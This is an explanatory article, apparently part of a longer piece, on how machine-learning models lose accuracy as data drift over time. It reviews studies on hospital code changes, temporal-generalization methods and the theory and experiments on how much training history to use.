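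For each of the 128 combinations they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. They measured the relative error,

relative error = squared error at the later time ÷ squared error just after training,

so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. They left out datasets with abrupt changes, and kept only combinations in which the model initially explained 70 to 90 percent of the variation in the outcome.

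Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91 percent of the 128 combinations, an often-quoted figure, but they do not state how much the error had to rise, or how soon, to count as degradation. In a separate analysis of how long models stay accurate, they use a doubling of the error as the limit, but they do not connect that limit to the 91 percent. The figure may therefore include models whose error rose by only a few percent over several years along with models whose error rose sharply.

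The figure also doesn't measure how much retraining would have helped, because Vela and colleagues never compared an old model with an up-to-date one on the same later data. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover flights or share prices. Airports have weather and airlines in common, and share prices move together, so the 128 combinations amount to far fewer than 128 independent tests.

On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression, with the same training and test data, stayed accurate for several years. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from changes in the data, and that its causes should be corrected in the models.

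I think that goes too far. A model's expected error cannot change unless the distribution of the data does, so something in the data must have changed. But a change too small to notice in a plot can still make one model less accurate and not another. Two models can agree on almost all the training data and disagree outside its range. For example, ridge regression extends the same straight line to new inputs, while a neural network's predictions can curve in ways the training data does not constrain. As the inputs drift out of the old range, the model whose predictions there happen to be accurate seems not to age. Vela and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suspect numerical instability, and report that a model's settings, the amount of training data and even the random starting values can change how it ages.

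The length of the training window also affects which patterns last. Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network on Basel weather twice, once on a year of data and once on three months. With three months of data, the error rose and fell over the year and reached higher peaks than with a full year. A network that has seen only one season can't learn how the others differ, so it applies winter relationships in July.

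They also refitted a ridge regression on successive three-month windows of the waiting-time data and tracked its coefficients, which is like measuring b_t in the lending example. Depending on the window, patients' age and gender raised the predicted wait, lowered it, or made no difference. Some of these reversals may be chance, since three months of data give imprecise coefficients. In other cases the median error hardly changed but the spread widened, with the best quarter of simulated deployments staying accurate while the worst quarter got worse.

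### Removing the part that expires by hand

Developers sometimes know which patterns hold only for a certain period. In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used a new code for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, changed from code 211 to code 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied how this change affected models that predict whether a patient will die in intensive care and whether the stay will exceed three days.

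They used 21,877 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of the hospital's records from 2001 to 2012. The public version disguises the dates to protect patients, so earlier researchers had split the patients at random. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years under a special agreement and compared three ways of training:

- 2001–2002 only: train once on the first two years and use the model for all later years.
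- Prior year: for each test year, train a new model on the year before.
- Full history: for each test year, train a new model on everything from 2001 up to the year before.

Each model received the patient's first 24 hours of data, with up to 181 kinds of laboratory results and vital signs. In the raw version, every code was a separate input. The grouped version used clinicians' knowledge to merge codes that measured the same thing, which reduced the 181 inputs to 68. For example, codes 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate", and three kinds of glucose test became one. The table shows the AUC for predicting death with full-history training. The largest drop is the difference between the score in 2003, the first test year, and the lowest score in a later year.

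| Model | Average AUC, raw | Average AUC, grouped | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The last two are recurrent networks, which process the day hour by hour. On the grouped data, they scored lower than the two simpler models. For predicting long stays, grouping cut the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

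A fast heart rate was just as worrying in 2009 as in 2007, but the models with raw inputs had learned this pattern from code 211, which was empty after the switch to new codes. Retraining every year on the full history did not fix this quickly, because almost all the training cases still used the old codes for some time. GRU-D, which is designed to handle missing values, started to recover after about two years of new data.

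Automatic methods did less well than the manual grouping. Nestor and colleagues tried a standard statistical method that compressed the inputs into 68 combinations, but it did worse than the raw codes. They also used a medical dictionary to match codes by their written descriptions. This helped GRU-D and logistic regression somewhat, but the performance of the random forest and the LSTM did not recover.

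Some of the improvement in the table has nothing to do with 2008. More than 90 percent of the raw hourly values were missing, and grouping lowered this to 78 percent, which should help in any year. Grouping raised the average AUC of logistic regression by 0.17, more than the model's largest drop with raw codes. The grouping is also specific to this hospital, so clinicians at another hospital would have to redo it. It corrects only for a change in how the hospital recorded its patients. If a new treatment changed which patients survive, the grouped inputs would keep their meaning, but their relation to the outcome would change.

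### Training methods that look for lasting patterns

In most datasets nobody can list the patterns that will expire, so researchers have tried to design training methods that find the lasting ones automatically. The Wild-Time benchmark of 2022 was an early broad test of such methods on data that changed naturally over time. Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods on it, including standard training, which minimises the average error.

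Four of the methods treat the past as a set of different environments, a technique that researchers had developed for data from different places or sources. Yao and colleagues adapted three of them by cutting the training years into overlapping windows:

- CORAL pushes the network to represent the data from each window in a statistically similar way.
- IRM looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best in every window.
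- GroupDRO minimises the error on whichever window is currently the worst.

The fourth, LISA, blends pairs of training examples so that the network relies less on features that vary between environments. Other methods update a network period by period. The simplest is fine-tuning, which continues training on each new period's data. The table shows five methods' scores on future data, with standard training's in-period score for comparison. The scores are accuracies, except for hospital mortality, where they are AUCs in percent.

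| Task | In-period, standard | Future, standard | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 97.99 | 79.50 | 77.53 | 80.46 | 77.06 | 81.98 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.07 | 54.07 | 49.43 | 45.00 | 43.87 | 44.25 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 57.31 | 56.53 | 56.12 | 62.19 |
| Hospital mortality | 90.89 | 72.89 | 77.98 | 76.16 | 76.88 | 63.37 |
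| News headlines | 79.40 | 70.42 | 70.05 | 70.21 | 69.53 | 69.59 |
| Research papers | 53.78 | 45.94 | 42.32 | 35.75 | 39.06 | 50.31 |

Yao and colleagues give the average drop as 20 percent, but the six drops for standard training in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15 percent of the in-period scores. None of the 13 methods consistently beat standard training, and none closed the gap. The best result on portraits, 84.25 percent, came from averaging a network's weights over the later part of its training, and it was still almost 14 points below the in-period score.

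The environment-based methods did best on hospital mortality, where all four scored 3 to 5 points above standard training. This may be chance, because standard training's score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs. The methods did worst on satellite images, where all four scored below standard training, GroupDRO by 10 points. On research papers, IRM also scored 10 points below standard training, while fine-tuning scored 4 points above it. Yao and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's gain to the gradual change in the dataset, which favours models that give more weight to the latest periods.

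The lending example suggests two reasons why searching for unchanging patterns can backfire. First, it discourages using anything that varies between the training windows, though a slowly weakening pattern is worth using until it has lost about half its strength. For example, a subject's fashionable vocabulary in 2015 may still be a good clue in 2017. Second, a pattern can be stable in every training window and change afterwards. The portrait networks were trained on pictures from 1930 to 1970, and comparing pictures from those years cannot show which differences between boys' and girls' portraits disappeared later.

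### Methods that anticipate the shift

If b_t has fallen steadily for ten years, a model could use the trend to estimate next year's value instead of using last year's or ignoring the landline. Researchers call this temporal domain generalization. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes between building a model that works on the next, unseen period and producing suitable model weights for any future date.

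*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) adapts TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, to relationships that change over time. TabPFN takes a whole training table as its input and predicts the new rows directly, without fitting a separate model. It can do this because its developers trained it beforehand on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a random causal model in which some variables influence others. Helli and colleagues made the strength of some of these influences shift over time, using a second random causal model that takes the date as its input to determine the shifts. After training on about 30 million such tables, the network can use the dated rows of a new table to estimate how relationships have been changing and extrapolate those changes.

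They tested it on eight artificial and ten real datasets, with these results on data from after the cutoff:

| | Best alternative | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 |
| Artificial data, AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Real data, accuracy | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Real data, AUC | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Real data, calibration error (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.062 |

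On real data, the ranking of cases hardly improved, but accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the predicted probabilities became more reliable. The probabilities improved partly because the network becomes less certain the further ahead it predicts. In-period accuracy, however, was slightly lower than ordinary TabPFN's, at 0.814 against 0.822. Helli and colleagues note that their artificial datasets shift more strongly on average than real ones, whose shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. The method handles only small to medium-sized tables, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of rows.

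*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) describes a method that works with networks of up to 8 billion weights. In one artificial test, two interlocking crescents of points rotate by 18 degrees per period. After training on 15 periods, the method classified the points in the next five with over 97 percent accuracy. A steady rotation can be fully predicted from the past, but most real datasets have no such known path.

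Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested the idea on real data, including news text and four of the Wild-Time datasets. They updated a network period by period and kept a copy of its weights θ each time. They then tried to predict the next set of weights by extending the latest change:

predicted weights = θ_t + α · (θ_t − θ_{t−1}),

where α sets how far to go. With α = 1, the method assumes that the next change will equal the last one, and with α = 0 it uses the latest network unchanged. They also tried averaging the older copies, and shrinking all the weights of the latest network a little.

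None of these methods consistently beat the latest network. Shrinking the weights helped on the two news-text tasks but not on the Wild-Time data. Extrapolation usually did worse than no extrapolation. To see whether a poor choice of α was to blame, Madaan and colleagues tuned it on future data for news summarisation, which a real developer could not do. The best value varied from month to month and was often below 1 or even negative, meaning that the weights should have moved back towards the older ones. Part of the problem is that two networks can behave the same with very different weights, so the difference between two sets of weights may have little to do with changes in the world. Training each network from the previous one's weights reduced this problem, but the latest network was still hard to beat. Madaan and colleagues conclude that researchers should first work out which assumptions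 about the change are reasonable, because without any assumption the future could look like anything.

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, report better results with a method that predicts far fewer values. They first train one network on all past periods, then fine-tune it on each period separately, from newest to oldest, to produce one "expert" per period. They use a few numbers to summarise how the experts' weights differ, forecast the future values of these numbers, and average the experts, giving the most influence to those closest to the forecast. The method assumes that the data change smoothly.

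Across seven datasets, the method raised accuracy on future data from 72.7 percent with standard training to 75.8 percent. Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, and the newest period's expert alone reached 74.1 percent. On the portraits, with a later cutoff than in Yao and colleagues' test, that expert raised accuracy from 88.5 to 95.4 percent and the full method reached 95.95 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from extra training on the latest pictures. On satellite images, the newest expert gave less than a third of the gain. Shuffling the order of the training periods, which removed any trend to forecast, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on satellite images and by half a point on portraits.

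## How much history to train on: the theory

A developer who retrains a model has to decide how far back the training data should go. Old cases can contain patterns that no longer hold, like the landline in the lending example. But dropping them leaves fewer cases, and a model trained on few cases picks up chance patterns in the sample. Since the early 1990s, theorists have worked out how long a recent window (the last n cases, with older ones discarded) should be when the data drift slowly.

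### The trade-off

Suppose a lender uses a linear rule with nine inputs to classify applicants as likely or unlikely to default. Training picks the linear rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the last n cases. That rule's excess error is the share of today's applicants it gets wrong, minus the share the best linear rule would get wrong.

The result depends on two properties of the problem:

- The complexity d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules it is the number of inputs plus one, so here d = 10.
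- The drift D is the most that any rule's expected error rate can change between one case and the next.

With few cases, a bad rule can look good by luck. This sampling error is at most about √(d/n) for all the rules at once.

Drift adds a different error. For a case that is k steps old, a rule's error rate may have differed from today's by as much as kD. The cases in the window are about n/2 steps old on average, so the measured error rates can be off by nD/2. This counts twice, because drift can make the chosen rule look better than it is and the best rule look worse. Together, with the constants set to 1,

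excess error ≤ √(d/n) + nD.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best window and its error:

n* = (d / 4D²)^(1/3), excess error ≈ 1.9 · (dD)^(1/3).

For d = 10 and D = 0.0001 (at most one percentage point of change per hundred cases), the best window is about 630 cases.

| Cases in the window | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
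| 315 | 0.178 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 1,260 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | over 1 |

A window half or twice as long as n* raises the total error by only 11 to 14 percent, so the developer doesn't need to find n* exactly. If the drift were eight times slower, n* would be four times larger, about 2,500 cases, and the error at n* would halve.

The error would shrink towards zero as the lender collected more cases if there were no drift, but drift keeps it at 0.19 however many years of records the lender has. Training on cases older than the most recent 630 or so adds more error from drift than it removes from sampling.

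Collecting cases faster does help. D measures the drift per case, so a lender with eight times as many applications a month has an eighth of the drift from one application to the next. Its best window contains four times as many cases but covers half as many months, and its error is half as large.

### Where the formula comes from

*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies a model in which the inputs keep the same distribution and the correct labels follow one of the available rules exactly, but that rule slowly changes. Helmbold and Long showed that a learner using only recent cases can keep its error below ε if the drift per case is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). They also proved that, for linear rules, no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d.

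Without noise in the labels, the sampling error falls as d/n, much faster than √(d/n). Minimising d/n + nD gives a window of √(d/D) cases and an error of 2√(dD), which is a square root instead of a cube root. In the example above, the window would be 316 cases and the error 0.06, about a third of the 0.19 with noisy labels.

Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the distribution of the inputs change instead. The error bound at first falls as d/t, where t is the number of cases, and then levels off at a value proportional to d^(2/3) · U^(1/2), where U is the largest change per step in the probability of any set of cases.

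The cube root appears when inputs and labels drift together and the labels may be noisy, as in most practical problems. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that an algorithm can get within ε of the best rule's error if the drift is at most on the order of ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that no algorithm can do so if the drift is above the order of ε³/d. Long later removed the logarithm, so the two limits now match.

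The derivation above follows Mohri and Muñoz Medina's *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012). Their version has constants C and C′ in front of the sampling error, and the 1.9 is for the special case where these add up to 1. They warn against expecting bounds of this kind to reach zero as the sample grows.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina also measured drift differently. Earlier authors measured how much the whole distribution changed, whether or not the change affected any rule's error. Mohri and Muñoz Medina used the discrepancy, which is the largest change in the error rate of any available rule. This is the D used here.

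They illustrate the difference with points spread over a tall, narrow strip. The strip extends far upwards from the origin in the first distribution and far downwards in the second, so the two hardly overlap and the older measure is close to its maximum. But if the rules depend only on a point's horizontal position, the discrepancy is zero. Similarly, a lender can keep training on its old records if the only change is in a field that its models don't use and that doesn't affect repayment.

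### Windows that set their own length

In practice nobody knows D. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed that a learner can do nearly as well without it. Their algorithm begins with the newest case and keeps doubling the window:

1. Measure each rule's error rate on the newest r cases and on the newest 2r cases, and find the largest difference for any rule.
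2. If that difference is no more than four times the estimated sampling error for r cases, double r and repeat.
3. Otherwise, stop and train on the newest r cases.

For yes-or-no labels, the developer can find the largest difference by ordinary training. The developer takes the newest 2r cases, flips the labels of the newer half and trains a rule on all of them. If the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, even the best rule gets about half of the labels wrong, because it can't fit both halves. A lower error rate means that the two halves differ more.

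Mazzetto and Upfal proved that, apart from a very small extra term, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best error their bound guarantees for any fixed window. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

A constant factor can still be large. In the earlier example, with every constant set to 1 and steady drift in one direction, the newest r and the newest 2r cases differ by rD/2, and the tolerance is 4√(d/r). The doubling stops at 4,096 cases, where the difference is 0.205 and the tolerance is 0.198. That window has a total error of about 0.46, compared with 0.19 at the best length.

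A simulation by Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, also suggests that the window can be too long. They estimated the current value of an oscillating signal from noisy observations. With the constants that the theory recommends, Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm had a mean squared error of about 0.51 whether the noise level was 0.2 or 1. Because the error didn't rise with the noise, it probably came from averaging in old observations.

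Baby and colleagues' own method estimates the latest value without choosing a window. It rewrites the sequence as differences between neighbouring blocks of time, in blocks of doubling length (a wavelet transform). It then shrinks all these differences, setting the smallest to zero because they may be noise, and reads off the latest value. With a smoother kind of wavelet, the error was 0.007 at the lowest noise level and 0.129 at the highest. For classification, the method needs one training run, whereas Mazzetto and Upfal's needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, but the error guarantee of Baby and colleagues' method is weaker by about the same factor.

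Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, use a test that is easier to apply to ordinary models. They fit a model on each candidate window and compare it with the model from every shorter window, using the shorter window's data. They reject a window if its model is clearly worse in any of these comparisons, then use the longest window that passes. They call this "expansion until proven guilty". In a test on scheduling nurses for New York emergency visits, it cut the cost by 3 to 64 percent compared with other ways of choosing data.

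Their method compares only the fitted models, while Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm requires a search over all possible rules. Mazzetto and Upfal acknowledge that an exact search is computationally hard for many kinds of models. An approximate search that is off by a factor of α worsens their guarantee by a factor of up to about α².

The same trade-off applies to the data used to judge a model. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a longer window to measure a model's error when the data are stable and a shorter one when they fluctuate. Baby and colleagues compared their wavelets with this method on 192 months of apartment sales in Dubai. Each month, they used each method to pick one of ten price models based on errors on past and current validation data. With 1 percent of the data held out for validation, the simpler wavelet method had a test error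 9 percent lower than the adaptive window's. With 5 percent held out, its error was 2 percent higher. More elaborate smoothing across time seems to help mainly when there is little validation data.

Some problems require estimating a distribution, such as the current shares of malware families, rather than a prediction rule. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives a method for this that adapts its window of recent samples and estimates the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case. Unlike earlier methods, it doesn't need a fixed list of categories, so new ones can appear.

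### Weighting old data instead of dropping it

A window gives each case a weight of either 1/n or zero. The developer can instead let the weight decline with age, so that old cases still count a little. If w_k is the weight of a case that is k steps old, and the weights add up to 1, the same reasoning as before gives

excess error ≤ √(d · Σ w_k²) + 2D · Σ k · w_k.

Spreading the weight over more cases lowers the first part, and moving weight to older cases raises the second. In the example, the best exponential weights, which fall by the same proportion at every step, halve about every 218 cases and give a total error of 0.19, the same as the best window. The weights that minimise this bound fall in a straight line to zero and lower the total by only about 4 percent. So under slow, steady drift, weighting has little advantage over a window of the right length.

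Mohri and Muñoz Medina proposed choosing the weights from the discrepancies, so that a period that resembles the present counts more even if it is old. In a small simulation, their weights beat both equal weights and a fixed window of 100. But the simulation used the true discrepancies, which a developer would have to estimate.

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, start from a different model of change. They assume that the developer has already dealt with predictable trends and seasons. What remains is a large number of small, random changes, which make some kinds of case more common and others rarer in each period. Let W_t be the random factor by which period t does this, and let β_k be the weight on the data from k periods ago. For periods of equal size, the expected excess error is then proportional to

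E[(W_(T+1) − Σ β_k · W_(T+1−k))²] + r · Σ β_k²,

where T+1 is the period to predict and r is large when sampling noise is large relative to the random shifts. The first part measures how badly the weighted past matches the coming period, and the second measures sampling noise. Three common practices come out as the best weights under different conditions:

| Condition | Best weights on K past periods |
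|---|---|
| Sampling noise dominates | The same weight for every case |
| Shifts dominate, and a share φ of each shift carries over to the next period | φ + (1−φ)/K on the newest period, (1−φ)/K on each older one |
| Shifts dominate, and some of the change in each period is a passing disturbance | A part that decays exponentially with age, plus a small equal share for each period |

In the middle row, each older period's weight shrinks as K grows, but their total weight stays near 1−φ. Using only the newest data is therefore optimal only if φ is close to 1, meaning that shifts carry over almost completely. If φ is 0.5, about half of the weight should go to older periods. Unlike in the worst-case theory, old data never become worthless here, because the random factors fluctuate around a fixed centre.

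Jeong and colleagues tested the method on three real problems, starting with the school portraits from Wild-Time. They took networks that Yao and colleagues had trained with 11 methods on portraits from before 1970, kept the networks' internal features, and trained a small new classifier on top of each with weighted data. Accuracy on later portraits rose for ten of the 11 networks, and the average gain across all 11 was 2.8 points. For the network from standard training, accuracy rose from 80.9 to 84.0 percent. They did not test a new classifier trained on equally weighted data, so some of the gain may come from retraining the last part of the network rather than from weighting the data.

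The second problem was to predict the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, with weekly updates from 2006 to 2012. The method beat equal weights and a window of the latest ten weeks, but not exponential weights, which gave nearly the same error. The fitted weights looked much like exponential ones, so exponential weighting, the standard method in finance, was close to the best under this model.

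In the third, they predicted the length of New York taxi rides in late December 2022 from rides in December 2019, 2020 and 2021. They based each year's weight on how closely its November traffic speeds matched those of November 2022. The pandemic year 2020 usually got a weight of zero, and 2019 got slightly more than 2021. The resulting model beat both equal weights and training on December 2021 alone. They repeated the test 100 times with different samples of rides from the same years, so the result is firm for December 2022 but is little evidence of how often an older year would be the better guide.

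### Where the bounds mislead

The bounds assume that cases are independent and that the newest ones already have correct labels, which is often untrue in lending. They also assume that d is small compared with the number of cases. If d were a million, as it can easily be for a neural network, the formula would give an error of 8.8 with D = 0.0001, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Large networks often generalise much better than such bounds imply. For them, the formula at best indicates the direction of the trade-off, not the length of the window.

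A sudden break violates the assumption of slow drift. Suppose a lender has 10,000 cases, and the data were stable except for a change in lending rules that took effect 200 cases ago. A formula based on the average drift per case doesn't take the date of that change into account. If the change shifted some prediction rules' error rates by 30 percentage points, the 200 new cases are the better training set, with a sampling error of 0.22 compared with a total error above 0.6 for all the data.

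But if it changed error rates by at most 5 points, training on everything gives a total of about 0.13, so the lender should keep the old cases until about 640 new ones have come in. The best time to discard old data can therefore be well after the break, even when the lender knows exactly when the break happened.

When the date of the break is unknown, a developer can use a drift detector, a program that signals when the data seem to have changed. But most detectors also need a window, and according to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), the vast majority leave its size for the user to set. Large windows can miss rapid changes and small ones can miss gradual changes, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. The developer therefore still has to choose a window size, now for the detector instead of the model.

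The formula also assumes that older data differ more from the present, which is wrong if past conditions return. Mazzetto and Upfal construct an example in which the correct labels of two small groups of cases flip back and forth. Every step changes the distribution by D, but no past period differs from the present by more than D. With D = 0.0001, d = 2 and a million cases, using the standard formula means training on the latest 368 cases, with an error of 0.11. Training on all the data would give an error of a few thousandths.

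A window of recent data also can't leave out an unhelpful period. To include the last recession, a lender would have to train on all the years since, whereas weights like those in the taxi example can leave out the years in between.

*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) tested windows on simulated cycles. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only how well that option did. Its window should be long enough to average over a full cycle, or the algorithm will treat a regular swing as a lasting change. A short fixed window reacted quickly but made this error, while a long one avoided it but reacted slowly. A window that kept doubling made no false switches and detected real changes 27 percent faster on average than the long one, though it took 1.36 times as long as a window set with knowledge of the cycle's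 length.

Finally, the formula uses one D for the whole model, although parts of a model can age at different speeds. Some decision tree methods give each part its own window. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes Hoeffding Adaptive Trees, which have a drift detector at every branching point. If one branch starts to perform badly, the method replaces only that branch.

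A neural network has a similar division. Its early layers turn the input into general features, such as the shapes in a portrait, and its final layer combines these features into a prediction. As an invented example, suppose the features have a complexity of 1,000 and drift by 0.0000001 per case, while the final layer has a complexity of 10 and drifts by 0.0001. The formula gives a window of about 290,000 cases for the features and 630 for the final layer, and the two errors add up to 0.28. With a single window for both, the best length is about 2,900 cases and the error is 0.88.

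This suggests learning the features from a long history and fitting the final layer on recent data. The results above don't prove that this works, because none of them shows that the errors of the two parts simply add up. In the portrait test by Jeong and colleagues, retraining only the last part of each network with weights that could favour newer portraits usually raised accuracy, which is consistent with the idea. The approach should fail when the features themselves become outdated, as they did when the Boston hospital changed its codes.

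## Recent data against full history: the experiments

Developers can't use the error formula for drifting data directly because nobody knows the drift rate in advance. But anyone with dated records can choose a past date, train one model on the latest data before it and another on all the data before it, and see which predicts the following years better.

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, did this on eight medical datasets from six sources. Their procedure, called EMDOT after the paper's title, imitates a hospital that trains a new model in every period:

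1. Choose a simulated deployment date and set aside everything after it.
2. Train a model on cases from before that date, and choose its settings on validation cases from the same periods.
3. Score the model on held-out cases from the latest period, then on all the cases from each later period.
4. Move the date forward by one period and start again.

This fills in the diagonal of a score matrix and every cell to its right. Zhou and colleagues did it with three training sets:

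- The recent window contains the last four periods.
- Full history contains every period so far.
- The same-size sample is a random selection from full history, cut down to the number of cases in the window.

A period is a month in the two COVID-19 datasets and a year in the others, so the window covers four months or four years.

| Data | What the model predicts | Dates | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
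| Breast cancer registry | Survival for five years | 1975–2013 | 462,023 |
| Colon cancer registry | Survival for five years | 1975–2013 | 254,112 |
| Lung cancer registry | Survival for five years | 1975–2013 | 457,695 |
| National COVID-19 records | Death of a hospital patient | March 2020 – May 2022 | 941,140 |
| COVID-19 records from southwestern Pennsylvania | Death within 90 days | March 2020 – February 2022 | 35,293 |
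| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | Death in intensive care | 2009–2020 | 53,050 |
| Liver transplant waiting list | Death within 180 days | 2005–2017 | 143,709 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 14 diagnostic labels | 2010–2018 | 376,204 |

Zhou and colleagues trained logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on the seven tables of patient data, and DenseNet-121, a neural network for images, on the X-rays. All scores are AUCs.

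### Separating sample size from age

If full history beats the recent window, the reason could be that it contains more cases or that the older cases are useful in themselves. The same-size sample separates the two. Let F, S and W be the scores of the models trained on full history, the same-size sample and the window. Then

F − W = (F − S) + (S − W).

F and S come from the same mix of years and differ only in the number of cases, so F − S measures the effect of the extra cases. S and W use the same number of cases but differ in the age of those cases, so S − W measures the effect of replacing recent cases with older ones. If age matters only because old patterns no longer hold, S − W should be negative.

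Zhou and colleagues compared the three training sets with logistic regression (and DenseNet on the X-rays), averaging over deployment dates for each length of gap:

| Data | Window against full history | Same-size sample |
|---|---|---|
| National COVID-19 | Window better at every gap | About as good as full history |
| Regional COVID-19 | Full history better | About as good as the window |
| Intensive care, liver, X-rays | Window equal or slightly better with no gap, worse with any gap | About as good as the window |
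| Breast and lung cancer | Equal at short gaps, window worse at gaps of 8 to 22 years | Better than the window at those gaps |
| Colon cancer | Little difference | Little difference |

In the national COVID-19 data, reducing the full history to the size of the recent window did not hurt performance. Logistic regression already had as many cases as it could use, so only more recent data could improve it. An average four-month window in these data contains about 139,000 patients.

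In the regional data, an average window contains about 5,900 patients. The model trained on the window did no better than the one trained on the same-size sample, so recency helped little, but the additional cases in the full history did help.

The two datasets cover almost the same months of the same pandemic, so how fast the disease and its treatment changed can't by itself explain the opposite results. The datasets also differ in size, and the regional records include laboratory results and medications, while the national ones contain mostly demographics and symptoms. The national data cover only patients who were already in hospital.

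On the intensive care, liver and X-ray data, models trained on the window matched or slightly beat those trained on full history only when tested on the period in which training ended. A developer who compared in-period scores might have picked the window and deployed the worse model. All three datasets were fairly stable over time, though for the two from the MIMIC databases this may be partly an artefact. MIMIC gives only a three-year range for each patient's date, and Zhou and colleagues used the midpoint, which blurs any sudden change. MIMIC-IV also omits records from before the Boston hospital's 2008 change of software, which had hurt models trained on the database's predecessor.

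### Cancer codes that came and went

Sample size can't explain the cancer results, since the same-size sample also beat the window. The likely reason is that the registries repeatedly changed how they coded the extent of the disease.

Lung cancer is the clearest example. In 1983 the registries introduced a four-digit coding system, and the AUC of newly trained models jumped. It jumped again in 1988, when a ten-digit system replaced the four-digit one. The registries dropped the ten-digit codes in 2003.

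The training data from 1992 to 1995 included only patients with ten-digit codes, so a model trained on it had no examples without them, but those fields were blank after 2003. The full history also included patients diagnosed between 1975 and 1987, who had no ten-digit codes, so a model trained on it had to use fields that were still recorded after 2003, such as age and tumour type.

The timing fits this explanation. The first four-year window without any patients from before 1988 ends in 1991, 22 years before the last test year. Beyond a gap of 22 years, all the window models were trained on some patients without the ten-digit codes, and the window caught up with full history. The window also caught up because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the longest gaps are only available for the earliest deployment dates, when the window and full history contain almost the same cases.

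Old data helped here because the change in 2003 brought back something like the situation before 1988. The Boston hospital's code change in 2008 had no such precedent, so retraining on full history was slow to help there. Even for cancer, old data gave only partial protection, and several full-history models across the three registries still lost a lot of AUC around 2003.

The cancer simulation also overstates how well both training sets would work in practice. Its 1995 window includes five-year survival outcomes for patients diagnosed between 1992 and 1995, which no hospital could have known in 1995. Waiting five years for those outcomes would lengthen every gap between training and test data.

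### Random splits and simple models

Zhou and colleagues also trained models the usual way, on a random split of data from all the years, and tested them on each year's held-out patients. These models mostly scored higher than any model a hospital could have had at the time. Researchers in the field rarely split data by time, so few would have noticed. According to the supplement to *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, 21 of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health ignored time when they split their data, and the other two probably did too.

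Random splits were also misleading about which kind of model to use. The table shows the AUCs from random splits, and the last column shows how the same kinds of model compared when Zhou and colleagues tested them at growing gaps between training and test data.

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network | Logistic regression over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.891 | Passed the network after 30 years, never the trees |
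| Colon cancer | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.869 | Passed both after 4 to 5 years |
| Lung cancer | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.898 | Passed both after about 4 years |
| National COVID-19 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.852 | Passed both after about 7 months |
| Regional COVID-19 | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.928 | About equal throughout |
| Intensive care | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.898 | Ahead from the start |
| Liver waiting list | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.847 | Never passed the trees |

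The more complex models were never more than 0.015 ahead on random splits, and in three datasets this lead disappeared within a few years or months. One would expect this if part of the lead came from weak patterns specific to the training years, like the landline in the lending example.

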